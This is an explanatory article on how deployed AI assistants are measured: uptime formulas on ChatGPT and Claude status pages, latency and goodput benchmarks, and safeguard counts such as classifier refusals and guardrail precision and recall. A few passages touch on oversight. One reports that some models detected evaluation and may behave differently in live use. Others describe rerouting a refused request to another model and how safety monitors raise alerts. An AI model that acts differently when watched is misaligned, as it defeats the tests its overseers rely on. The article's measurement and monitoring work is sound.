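# Operational metrics for deployed AI assistants: what service, interaction and safeguard indicators show

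## What is counted when an AI assistant is in use

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, which learned from large amounts of text and writes its answers one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Companies offer assistants as chat applications, sell access to them to software developers, and use them in customer service and programming. The company running an assistant monitors it from day to day through operational metrics, which are counts of things such as failed requests, seconds customers waited, answers they rated, and exchanges a safety filter stopped.

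The practice of counting errors and delays comes from ordinary web services, where many faults show up that way. Assistants are harder to judge by these counts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that a machine learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its relevance, fairness or safety deteriorates. If an assistant misstates a refund rule in a well-formed answer delivered on time, the server still logs a success.

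### One request, step by step

When a customer asks the assistant in a travel company's app to move a hotel booking by one day, the app can record when the customer pressed send, when the first words of the answer appeared, and whether the customer gave up before then.

The message goes to a gateway, the company's entry point for internet traffic. The gateway checks that the sender has an account, limits how much each customer can send, and passes the request on. Here the company can count requests received, requests rejected for exceeding a limit, and replies by status code. Status codes are three-digit numbers that web servers use to report an outcome. Codes in the 400s indicate a fault in the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a fault on the server's side. These counts don't include messages that the phone network dropped on the way.

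The next step is an input check. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs in production at Uber. A classifier, in this case a small language model, labels every request "allow" or "block" before the assistant reads it. The customer has to wait for this decision, so the engineers wanted it in under 100 milliseconds and chose a model with a median time of 95 milliseconds. The check produces counts of allowed and blocked requests and the time taken for each decision.

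The request then waits for room on the processors that run the model. vLLM's *Production Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source program for serving language models, lists metrics for how many requests are waiting, how many are running, and how long each one spent in the queue. It also lists the wait for the first token, the gaps between later tokens, the number of tokens read and written, the total time, and a running total of requests completed successfully. Nearly all of these measure speed and volume. A counter of "corrupted" requests comes a little closer to measuring content, but it only records cases where the model's internal scores contain values that are not numbers, so it would miss an answer that gave the wrong check-in date.

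To change the booking, the assistant has to use a tool, which is other software it can call, in this case the hotel's reservation system. The model writes the call, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. This loop may run many times before the customer gets a final answer. Before any call with consequences, a permission check determines whether the action is allowed, needs the customer's consent, or is forbidden. The company can count calls made, calls that failed, permissions requested and granted, actions stopped, and runs that reached a limit on the number of steps. Anthropic's *stop reasons*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lists reaching that limit separately from a refusal. These counts matter because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, the final response can hide endless loops, half-finished tasks, or a correct answer reached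 through an unsafe action. Uber's guardrail does not inspect the steps in between, so its totals cover only what customers wrote and what the assistant finally replied.

An output check allows or blocks the finished answer, and the app displays it if allowed. After that, the countable events are customer actions, such as pressing a thumbs-down button, asking the same question again, demanding a human agent, or returning the next day.

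Several of these quantities depend on where they are measured. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, compares three options. Server logs are easy to collect but omit every request that failed to reach the server. Scripted test requests sent from outside catch those failures but may miss a fault that affects only some users. Code on the user's device gives the most accurate picture, but someone has to build it and keep the service that collects its data reliable. If a company reports "response time" without saying where it was measured, readers can't tell which of the three methods it used.

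### Service, interaction and safeguard indicators

An indicator is a quantity computed from live use, such as the share of requests that fail in an hour. Indicators along the request path fall into three groups. Service indicators cover uptime, latency (how long users wait) and errors, and engineers collect them at the gateway, the queue and the model. Interaction indicators cover what users do and say, including ratings, retries, return visits and requests for a human. Safeguard indicators cover the input, permission and output checks, and any monitor that runs beside them.

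Safeguards produce several kinds of event, which are useful to distinguish. One is a barrier rejection, which blocks a request, an answer or an action. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several recent Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. When they do, the developer receives the label "refusal" and the policy area concerned.

A constraint activation limits or changes what the assistant does while the exchange goes on. The same Anthropic guide explains how a developer can send a declined request to another Claude model, which will usually answer it. The first model's tally then includes a rejection and the conversation's tally includes a rerouting, so a company that adds the two tallies together counts the same message twice.

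A watchdog alert is a notice from a separate automatic monitor that a measured value has crossed a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) examines monitors that track a safety score as a model generates output and raise an alarm when the score passes a preset limit. A single fixed limit proved simple and effective, though the monitor is "only as good as its signal". An alert does not stop anything by itself, so a person or another program has to act on it.

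None of these three names is standard. Providers speak of refusals, blocks, flags and alarms, and use the words loosely. "Flag" is especially ambiguous because a flag rate is the share of traffic that a detector marks, whether or not anything is then blocked. Anthropic's documentation explains the label "refusal" in two ways. *Handling stop reasons* says it means that Claude declined to respond over safety concerns, whereas *Refusals and fallback* attributes it to classifiers. The Chinese edition of *handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. If a classifier intervenes while the answer is being written, the response is labelled "refusal". If the input fails a validity or copyright check, the result is an error with code 400. If the model itself decides to decline, it does so in ordinary text, with no special code. A developer who counts only the label will therefore miss every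 refusal of this last kind.

Whether a refusal is labelled an error also affects the service figures. Anthropic describes a classifier's refusal as "a normal response, not an error". The worked example in Google's handbook counts only status codes in the 500s as failures and everything else as a success. Under that rule, all three of Anthropic's cases are successes, so the success rate would not change even if a classifier wrongly blocked half the day's customers.

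These metrics may eventually have common names. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports measurements, has drafted a vocabulary in *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, which still has the status "Development". Its seven metrics cover tokens, durations and waiting times, and can describe operations such as running a tool, but none of them measures safeguards.

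### Objectives and error budgets

A metric becomes useful for decisions once it has a target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* calls this target an objective, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. A service level agreement is a contract that adds consequences, such as a refund, if the company misses the target. Google recommends calculating indicators as good events divided by all events, so that 0% means nothing works and 100% means nothing is broken. The error budget is the difference between the objective and 100%.

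A 99.9% uptime objective allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days, which is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes and matches the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Each additional nine divides this budget by ten, so 99.99% allows 4.32 minutes. The budget can also be counted in requests. A service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks under a 99.9% objective may fail 3,000 of them, so one outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

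Counting minutes of downtime can give a different result from counting failed requests. Suppose half of all requests fail for one hour. If the company counts any disturbance as downtime, it exceeds its monthly downtime budget by almost 17 minutes. If it instead weights the hour by the share of requests that failed, it counts 30 minutes of downtime and still meets its objective. Google prefers to use the share of failed operations when a service can be partly available or its load varies through the day, and both conditions are common for assistants.

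Teams are meant to use the budget. Google considers 100% the wrong target, partly because changes to a system are the main cause of outages, so a team allowed no failures could never update anything. A team with budget left can release a new version, while one that has used it up has a reason to wait. The good events could also be correct answers instead of fast or error-free replies, if the company had a way of recognising correct answers at scale.

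### What a rate is a rate of

Every rate needs a numerator, a denominator and a period, and published figures often omit one of them. The choice of denominator affects the rate most. Suppose an assistant's input check blocks 40 messages in a day. The block rate depends on whether those 40 are divided by the number of messages, model requests, conversations or users. These totals can differ because one message can trigger several requests, particularly when tools are involved, and one user can hold several conversations.

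| Denominator | Total that day | With at least one block | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | 50,000 | 40 | 0.08% |
| Messages from users | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Conversations | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
| Users | 500 | 20 | 4% |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is fifty times the lowest. The period also matters. If the next 29 days are like this one, the rate per message stays at 0.4%, but the share of users who have encountered at least one block will tend to rise, because the same people could encounter one each day. A monthly figure per user therefore cannot be compared directly with a daily figure per message.

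A block rate also doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. To find out, someone has to determine which messages in a set are true cases, meaning messages the check should have stopped. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that the check flagged. The base rate is the share of true cases in all the traffic examined.

Pal and colleagues built such a set to test their guardrail. Its core is 2,076 messages written around four imaginary assistants, 892 that should be blocked and 1,184 that should not. In its best configuration, the guardrail let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked, for a recall of about 95%, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. At those rates, about 850 of some 893 blocks would be correct, so precision is also about 95%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is 43% in this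 set. If only one message in a thousand should be blocked, the same guardrail would produce far more false blocks than true ones.

Recall depends in turn on what counts as a true case. When the engineers gave the classifier only a list of forbidden requests, it caught 87.2% of hostile messages but 14.5% of harmless requests outside the assistant's job. Whether that makes it a good detector depends on which of the two the company wanted to stop. The labels follow the same description of permitted requests that the guardrail enforces, so the test measures agreement with the company's policy and would not reveal a mistake in it.

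Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure in live traffic. Reviewers can inspect the flagged messages, but to find the missed ones they have to check a sample of unflagged traffic.

### The state of the practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of how companies and agencies monitor deployed AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The researchers reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff, academics and people from industry. (They put total attendance at over 250, though the three head counts they list add up to 216.) They sorted the material from both into six categories of monitoring, which service, interaction and safeguard indicators cover unevenly.

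| NIST category | What it asks | Indicators that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Interaction, indirectly, through retries and requests for a human |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Service |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality output | Interaction |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attack and misuse | Safeguard |
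| Compliance | Whether it keeps to laws, standards and directives | Safeguard, in part |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes human flourishing | None |

The first row covers whether the assistant does its job. Most people would want to know this first, but the usual counts measure it only indirectly, through how users react.

Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all "nascent". Workshop participants complained that it is often unclear what to monitor and what to do once a monitor has found something odd. They also complained that logs are scattered across many machines, which makes service figures hard to assemble, and that pop-up surveys mostly reach people who ignore them or are already unhappy, so ratings come from an unrepresentative few. Participants also raised two general hazards of managing by numbers. Goodhart's law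 says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target, and the streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data are plentiful.

In the NIST report, operational and compliance monitoring drew a smaller share of the comments and excerpts than the other categories. Engineers may regard uptime and latency as solved problems, or few people may have thought to bring them up. We can't tell which from the number of quotations. The report gives a good account of what practitioners worry about, but it did not test whether any monitoring method works.

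In the later review by Naveed and colleagues, only nine of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool had evaluated it in live production. Another 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. No source covered a whole system from incoming data to business result. For generative AI, which assistants run on, most of the evidence came from vendors and other industry sources.

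Rao and colleagues give several reasons why offline evaluation, which means testing the assistant on prepared inputs outside live use, is not enough on its own. The same input can produce different outputs. Real users bring requests and circumstances that no tester foresaw. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in live use. Offline tests still have a great advantage, because the testers know the right answers. In live use, the right answer often arrives late, costs too much to establish, or never becomes available.

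Uber's engineers wrote the first description of permitted requests from the assistant's code and product documents. They then ran the guardrail in what they call shadow mode, in which it judged real traffic without blocking anything. When they found legitimate requests that the description did not adequately cover, they added them.

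## Uptime: the published figures for ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, each maintain a public status page that lists recent faults and shows uptime for the last 90 days. On 4 September 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, these pages showed 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, the Claude chat application. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, that is 7.8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 hours for claude.ai. A 99.9% uptime target would have allowed each service about 2.2 hours.

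Developers reach the same models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The APIs had less downtime, about 1.3 hours at OpenAI (99.94% uptime) and 10.8 hours at Anthropic (99.5%).

A component on a status page is a product or feature that is tracked separately. On 26 August, Anthropic (2026) listed six components, with counted downtime ranging from zero to almost 14 hours. The table shows these figures alongside those Anthropic (2026) published on 10 June.

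| Component | 90 days to 10 June | 90 days to 26 August | Downtime to 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| Claude Code (programming) | 99.02% | 99.38% | 13.4 hours |
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Claude Cowork (office tasks) | 99.49% | 99.47% | 11.4 hours |
| Claude Console (developer accounts) | 99.33% | 99.87% | 2.8 hours |
| Claude for Government | 99.92% | 100.0% | none |

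Counted downtime for claude.ai fell from 25.5 hours to 13.8 between the two dates. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% uptime for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026, or about two hours of downtime, a quarter of the September amount. Uptime percentages are most useful for comparing a service with its own past, as long as the company hasn't changed how it counts downtime.

### From incident to percentage

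When something breaks, staff open an incident on the status page, post updates, and give each affected component a state. Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations* lists the possible states as operational, under maintenance, degraded performance, partial outage and major outage. Atlassian makes Statuspage, a widely used program for such pages. The symbol key on Claude's status page has the same wording as the key on Atlassian's own, so Anthropic probably uses Statuspage.

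Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* gives the formula:

uptime = 100% − (major-outage minutes + 0.3 × partial-outage minutes) ÷ all minutes in the period

Partial outages have a weight of 0.3 because they affect only some users, and Statuspage customers cannot change this weight. Degraded performance and maintenance do not count as downtime. Opening an incident does not lower the uptime percentage unless staff also move a component into one of the two outage states. Staff can correct the recorded downtime afterwards, for instance when someone forgot to close an incident. Atlassian recommends displaying uptime partly as "a sales tool".

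Under this formula, claude.ai's 13 hours could represent 13 hours of complete outage, 43 hours of partial outage, or a mixture. Many faults add no downtime. On 17 November, Anthropic (2026) listed claude.ai as "Degraded Performance" because a trial feature could not join some video calls. That seems a reasonable use of the label, since chats still worked. But an hour of very slow answers also adds no downtime, and a fault that makes answers worse without causing errors may never be recorded as an incident.

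Incident.io, a competitor to Statuspage, counts partial outages fully as downtime and degraded performance as uptime, according to its documentation, *Status Pages*. It also counts a group of components as up only when every component is up, whereas Statuspage averages the components' uptime. If voice mode, one of 15 components in a group, had a partial outage for three hours, incident.io would record 180 minutes of downtime for the group. Statuspage would count the outage as 54 minutes and average that over the 15 components, giving 3.6 minutes.

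OpenAI's labels match incident.io's. For example, *Increased errors for ChatGPT, Sora, and API* (2025) is labelled "Full outage", a term Statuspage doesn't use. This suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI uses incident.io. If it does, ChatGPT's 7.8 hours are undiscounted while claude.ai's 13 hours are discounted, so the real gap between the two services was wider than the percentages imply.

The label given to an incident can affect the uptime figure more than the formula does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT failing to load or save* (2026) describes an incident on 17 June that affected conversations, login and search, among other components. OpenAI classed it as "Degraded performance", which counts as zero downtime in both programs. Notebookcheck found Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, at 100% uptime on 4 September, one day after OpenAI had listed four Codex components in an incident lasting almost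 two hours. The Next Web (2026) reported that four had also been affected on 25 July. Two hours of counted outage would have lowered the figure to about 99.91%, so OpenAI presumably recorded these faults as degraded performance.

A company can also change how it classifies incidents. GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells a programming assistant called Copilot, used to class every incident as at least a partial outage. It then introduced a "degraded performance" state with a weight of zero, so an hour that would have counted as 18 minutes of downtime as a partial outage can now count as none. GitHub also moved faults at the companies supplying Copilot's models into a separate component, on the grounds that users can often switch to another model. Both changes make the reporting more precise, but they would also raise Copilot's uptime figure even if the service stayed the same.

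OpenAI notes that its uptime figures are aggregates "across all tiers, models and error types" and that an individual customer's availability may differ. In November 2026 it logged one incident of almost two hours for people on its Free and Go plans and another of 48 minutes for GPT-6 conversations on paid plans. Few customers would have experienced both incidents, but OpenAI's figure combines them into a single percentage for all customers.

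### Outages up to August 2024

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the performance-engineering conference ICPE, examines how assistants fail, using every outage and incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published on these status pages up to 31 August 2024. The data cover eight services and 542 incident reports. They are now more than two years old, and the products have changed a great deal, so the results are best read as a historical record.

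The study gives outage minutes before and after the 0.3 weighting, which OpenAI also used at the time. The percentages in the first two columns below are calculated from those totals and the length of each record.

| Service and period | Unweighted uptime | Weighted uptime | Median time to resolve | Median time between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2023 to August 2024 | 99.36% | 99.66% | 1.32 hours | 2.04 days |
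| Claude, July 2023 to August 2024 | 99.50% | 99.84% | 0.93 hours | 1.74 days |

The weighting removed 47% of ChatGPT's outage minutes and 67% of Claude's. The reduction was larger for Claude because almost all of its outages were partial. Claude's incidents were slightly more frequent but were resolved faster. A few long incidents raised the average resolution times well above the medians, to 3.64 hours for ChatGPT and 3.16 hours for Claude.

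Time to resolve runs from the first notice of an incident to the notice that it is over, which is often longer than users were affected. Chu and colleagues divided this time into investigating, repairing and checking that the repair held. Checking took 68% of the time for ChatGPT and 55% for Claude. A fix was already in place during that phase, and in the one outage they compared with user reports, complaints dropped sharply once the fix went out.

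They also found no correlation between outages at different providers, and suggested that customers could use one service as a backup for another. That advice looks weaker after 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had incidents within a few hours. None of the companies named a cause, and Notebookcheck found no official record to support the popular explanation that a shared Microsoft data centre had failed.

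### Time with no incident open

Some outside monitors use a much stricter definition. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* counts a provider as up only when its status page has no open incident of any kind. For the 90 days to about 24 November 2026, this gave uptime of 73.41% for ChatGPT and 79.85% for Claude, or 574 and 435 hours with an open incident. The official September figures had the opposite order, with ChatGPT ahead.

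The two periods hardly overlap, so the reversal could reflect a change in the services. A second monitor, Pingoru, allows a closer comparison. Its *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) and *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) use the official incident histories to count the hours in each month when an incident was open. The counts for June to August cover nearly the same 90 days as the September percentages.

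| | Hours with an incident open, June to August 2026 | Time with none open | Official uptime, 90 days to 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 458 of 2,208 | 79.3% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI | 855 of 2,208 (all products) | 61.3% | 99.64% (ChatGPT only) |

The total is therefore 13 hours or 458, depending only on how downtime is defined. The definition can also reverse a trend, as the share of time that Claude.ai had an incident open rose from about 6% in April and May to 21% in the following three months, while its official downtime roughly halved over much the same period. June accounts for 365 of the 458 hours, which suggests that a few incidents stayed open for days.

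Long-running incidents are often minor. The longest in Pulsetic's ChatGPT record lasted 93 hours and 27 minutes, which matches a notice OpenAI posted on 6 November about declined payments on some US business Mastercards. A week later, an incident involving delayed cost data stayed open for more than two days, although OpenAI said ChatGPT was unaffected. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 1 December 2026* (2026) counted 46 minutes of trouble because customers had errors when viewing their API usage.

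The figures also depend on which services are counted. In October, claude.ai had an incident open for 1% of the hours recorded, but Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which covers all of Anthropic's services, gives 28%.

The rules give very different downtime figures for Anthropic's outage of 29 September. Errors began at 14:00 UTC and ended at 14:59. Staff opened the incident at 14:21 and closed it at 16:27, after a long period of checking. Counting the time the incident was open gives just over two hours of downtime. Statuspage would record up to 59 minutes if staff marked the period of errors as a major outage, 18 minutes if they marked it as a partial outage, and none if they marked it as degraded performance.

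The stricter measure can also miss real failures. On 10 July, Anthropic reported two hours and 15 minutes of errors on two older models only after the errors had ended. Pingoru's record gives that notice a duration of zero.

### Minutes and requests

All of these figures are time-based, so an hour of downtime counts the same at any time of day. In a request-based figure, which Google prefers for services with uneven load, an outage in a busy hour lowers the figure more than one in a quiet hour. Suppose a service receives 216 million requests in 90 days, with 200,000 in its busiest hour of the day and 20,000 in its quietest, and fails completely for one hour.

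| Time of the outage | Requests lost | Time-based availability | Request-based availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest hour | 200,000 | 99.954% | 99.907% |
| Quietest hour | 20,000 | 99.954% | 99.991% |

If the company counts minutes, the service meets a 99.95% objective after either outage. If it counts requests, the service misses the objective after the daytime outage but meets it after the one at night.

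Chu and colleagues found that incidents clustered between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays. If demand also peaks at those times, time-based uptime overstates how reliable these services are for the typical request. Request counts are also distorted, because some programs retry a failed request many times and some people give up after one attempt.

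Contracts sometimes combine the two methods. Under a 2020 version of the service agreement for its own products, Atlassian counts a minute as downtime if more than 5% of the customer's requests fail in it, and as uptime if the customer sends none. This rule is stricter than Statuspage's, since a fault affecting one request in ten counts in full instead of at 30%. The result is also specific to each customer, unlike an aggregate percentage. On its Enterprise plan, Atlassian currently refunds 10% of the month's fee if uptime is at least 99% but below 99.9%, a range that would include claude.ai's 99.4%.

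### More incidents or more openness

Pulsetic counted 105 incidents for ChatGPT and 47 for Claude in the 90 days to late November. It classed 13 of ChatGPT's incidents and 29 of Claude's as major. IsDown's *OpenAI ChatGPT vs Claude* cautions that a service may report more incidents because it is more transparent.

OpenAI's list supports that caution, since it includes problems with advertising accounts, delays in customer support and a fault in the help centre's chat. A company that announced only complete outages would have fewer incidents and more time without an open incident, even if it answered no more requests. But a provider with many incidents may simply be unreliable, and its own status page can't show which explanation is right.

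User reports give a partial check on the published uptime figures. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* recorded 39 complaints about ChatGPT over 24 minutes around midnight UTC on 20 August. OpenAI acknowledged the problem 39 minutes after the first complaint, when the burst had already ended. With so few complaints, OpenAI may have had little to notice.

The raw number of complaints about a service depends heavily on how many people use it. On 3 September, reports on Downdetector, a site that collects complaints, peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, although Anthropic's longer incident that day lasted almost an hour more than OpenAI's. Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, adjusts for this by comparing each service with its own normal level. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla counted the days with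 more than ten times the median number of reports. Across four major AI applications, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

That result doesn't depend on what Anthropic chose to announce, so it is better evidence of service problems than a count of incidents. But a service that normally attracts few complaints can exceed ten times its median more easily than one that attracts many, and a fast-growing service will collect more complaints even if its failure rate stays the same. The share of requests that fail, broken down by model and subscription plan, would allow a fairer comparison, but the companies' uptime figures don't include the request counts needed to calculate it.

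## Latency: one open model served under rising load

Slow answers rarely count as downtime, so companies measure delay separately from uptime. A language model answers in two phases, and each causes a different kind of delay. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one. Chat applications usually stream the answer, displaying each piece as it arrives, so the customer waits for the answer to begin and then for the rest to appear.

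Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It covers the network, the queue and prefill, so it increases with the length of the prompt and with the number of other requests waiting. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between later tokens in one answer. End-to-end time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token. The usual formula is:

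TPOT = (end-to-end time − TTFT) ÷ (output tokens − 1)

Suppose the first token arrives after 0.4 seconds and the whole answer, 301 tokens long, takes 6.4 seconds. The other 300 tokens take 6 seconds, so TPOT is 20 milliseconds (ms), or 50 tokens per second. That is much faster than the typical reading speed of about 6 tokens per second given in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025).

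The acceptable delay depends on the use. Modular's *Key metrics for LLM inference*, a software company's guide for developers, suggests a TTFT under 500 ms for a chatbot and under 100 ms for code completion. For a long report that someone reviews once a day, 30 seconds in total may be fine.

### The CNCF experiment

Processors for language models are expensive, so a company wants each one to handle as many requests as possible. Throughput is the number of requests or tokens handled per second. Goodput is the number of requests completed per second that meet every latency target. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft vocabulary, computes goodput as throughput multiplied by the share of requests that meet the targets. A server that completes 10 requests per second, 70% of them within the targets, has a goodput of 7 requests per second.

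In July 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published an engineer's experiment on the difference between the two. The engineer used vLLM to serve Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA A10G, a modest processor with 24 GB of memory. The program GuideLLM sent synthetic requests. In the chatbot test, prompts had about 485 tokens and answers about 121.

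The engineer varied three vLLM settings: how much of the processor's memory vLLM could use, how many tokens it could handle in one step, and how many requests it could work on at once. The engineer then ran a search for the settings with the highest token throughput, counting both prompt and answer tokens. The only latency target was an average TTFT of at most 1.5 seconds, so TPOT had no target.

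GuideLLM gradually increased the request rate during each run, and throughput rose and then levelled off. The engineer scored each configuration on eight consecutive measurements from this plateau so that one chance peak would not determine the score. The table compares two of the configurations. The p95 is the value that 95% of measurements do not exceed.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 20 |
|---|---|---|
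| Average TTFT | 1,395 ms | 1,403 ms |
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 1,925 | 2,934 |
| Answer tokens produced per second | 478 | 690 |
| p95 TPOT | about 50 ms | about 494 ms |

Experiment 20 handled about 50% more tokens with almost the same average TTFT, but its p95 TPOT was nearly ten times as high. After the first token, the rest of a 121-token answer takes 6 seconds to arrive at 50 ms per token and almost a minute at 494 ms. At the slower rate, text appears at about 2 tokens per second, well below reading speed.

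This happens because vLLM advances all active requests by one token in each decode step. Fitting more work into a step increases total output, but the step takes longer, so every customer waits longer for the next token. The search limited TTFT but not TPOT, so it raised throughput even though this slowed streaming.

CNCF recommends maximising goodput instead of throughput, but it published no goodput figures, and its other figures don't show which configuration had more. Dividing the token rates by the average lengths gives roughly 4 requests per second for experiment 1 and 6 for experiment 20. If the only target were a TPOT of 50 ms, about 95% of the requests in experiment 1 would meet it, for a goodput of about 3.8. In experiment 20, the p95 shows only that at least 5% of requests would miss it. Goodput could be as high as 5.7 if all the others met the target, or close to zero if most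 of them narrowly missed it. The average TTFT leaves similar uncertainty, because many requests can exceed 1.5 seconds even when the average does not.

The engineer also ran two tests without a latency limit, sending requests as fast as the server would accept them. One imitated an agent, a program that makes many model calls in a row to finish a task. The two best configurations completed 6.20 and 6.11 requests per second, but their p95 TPOTs were 682 and 902 ms. The other test used answers of about 4,000 tokens, as a reasoning model might write. In that test, adding a stricter limit on the gap between tokens changed which configuration ranked first.

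### From spare capacity to overload

CNCF gave no separate results for each load level. The documentation for NVIDIA's measuring tool, *AIPerf*, has a table of results by load level, but for a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on faster processors. Each prompt had 1,000 tokens and each answer 500.

| Requests in progress at once | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Average TTFT |
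|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,045 | 365 | 250 ms |
| 50 | 12,890 | 326 | 270 ms |
| 100 | 22,521 | 285 | 347 ms |
| 200 | 35,999 | 239 | 420 ms |
| 500 | 29,836 | 129 | 1,129 ms |

As load rises to 200 requests, the company gets much more output, while service slows moderately for each user. At 500, total output is 17% lower than at 200 and the first token takes almost three times as long. If the TTFT target were one second and all requests at 200 met it, goodput would fall by more than throughput, because some requests at 500 must have missed the target.

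*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) also reports a marked rise in TTFT between 200 and 500 users, for three models that vLLM served on one A100 processor. Neither test measured the loads in between, so the rise may have started at different loads in the two tests. Where it starts depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the requests. AWS's *Key Metrics for Benchmarking LLMs* recommends finding this load by testing, then typically running at 50–70% of it.

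How a test creates load also affects the result. NVIDIA kept a fixed number of requests in progress, so a new one started only when another finished. Gaikwad calls this closed-loop load and notes that it cannot exceed the system's capacity. Real customers don't wait for one another, and an open-loop test reflects this by sending requests at a set rate however far behind the server is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an open-loop test on vLLM with up to 9 requests per second in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving* (SLO means service level objective). Once the server was full, extra requests waited in the queue without increasing throughput, so TTFT rose steeply.

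### Averages and tails

A mean can be far from what most customers experience. Suppose 95 of 100 requests have a TTFT of 0.4 seconds and the other five have a TTFT of 10 seconds. The mean is 0.88 seconds, which no customer experienced. The median (p50) is 0.4 seconds, and so is the p95, because exactly 95% of the requests have a TTFT of 0.4 seconds. The slow requests show up only in a higher percentile such as the p99, which is 10 seconds.

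This pattern is common when a model sometimes reasons before it answers. In *Decision Models* (2026), one model that chose when to reason had a median wait of 0.12 seconds over 1,000 requests, a p95 of 8.6 seconds and a maximum of 118 seconds. The mean, calculated from the total waiting time, was about 2.3 seconds, nearly twenty times the median.

Reporting only the p99 can also mislead. Agrawal and colleagues compared vLLM with Sarathi-Serve, another serving system, on summarising scientific papers. Sarathi-Serve had a shorter p99 gap between tokens but longer gaps around the p90, so the better choice depends on which delays matter for the application. A p99 also needs many measurements. Gaikwad sets a minimum of 1,000, of which only about ten lie beyond the p99.

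Rare delays are more likely to affect an agent's session than a single question from a person. If an agent makes 20 calls one after another and each has a 1% chance of exceeding the p99 latency, the chance of at least one such delay is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 85 calls in recorded sessions of coding agents, which raises the chance to 57%. Both figures assume that delays are independent. In practice a busy server slows many calls at once, so fewer sessions would have a delay, but those that did would tend to have several.

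Agents also send much longer prompts, because each call includes the record of earlier steps. Lau and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model with up to 80 requests in progress and measured a median TTFT of 0.34 seconds for chat and 11.7 seconds for the coding agent. Throughput was 13.5 requests per second for chat and 2.4 for the agent. A chat benchmark would therefore be a poor guide to how long programmers wait for an agent.

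### Objections to fixed latency targets

By 2024 many researchers were judging serving systems by goodput, with fixed limits on TTFT and on either TPOT or each gap between tokens. Wang and colleagues objected that these limits don't match the way people read. If ten tokens arrive quickly and the next comes a second later, the reader may still be reading the first ten and not notice the pause. If only two arrive before the pause, the reader has to wait. A limit on each gap gives the same result in both cases, and both can pass a limit on TPOT, because TPOT averages the gaps.

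Wang and colleagues also showed that a server can improve the figures without helping users, by holding back finished tokens and releasing them at an even pace, just within the limit. When they tried this, the longest gaps shrank and throughput stayed the same, but most tokens reached the user later and the time users spent waiting for text did not fall.

Goodput creates a worse incentive. Under a TTFT target of 1.5 seconds, a request whose first token arrives after 1.6 seconds adds nothing to goodput, even if the rest of the answer is prompt. A company that maximised goodput would do best to abandon that request and use the processor time for another, even though most customers would rather have a slightly late answer than none.

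As an alternative, Wang and colleagues gave each token a deadline based on reading speed. If a reader needs V seconds per token, token number i is due at V × i. The reader's waiting time is the largest amount by which any token misses its deadline. Their replacement for goodput, smooth goodput, gives partial credit to late answers:

benefit of a request = tokens produced − α × f(waiting time)

smooth goodput = total benefit ÷ length of the period

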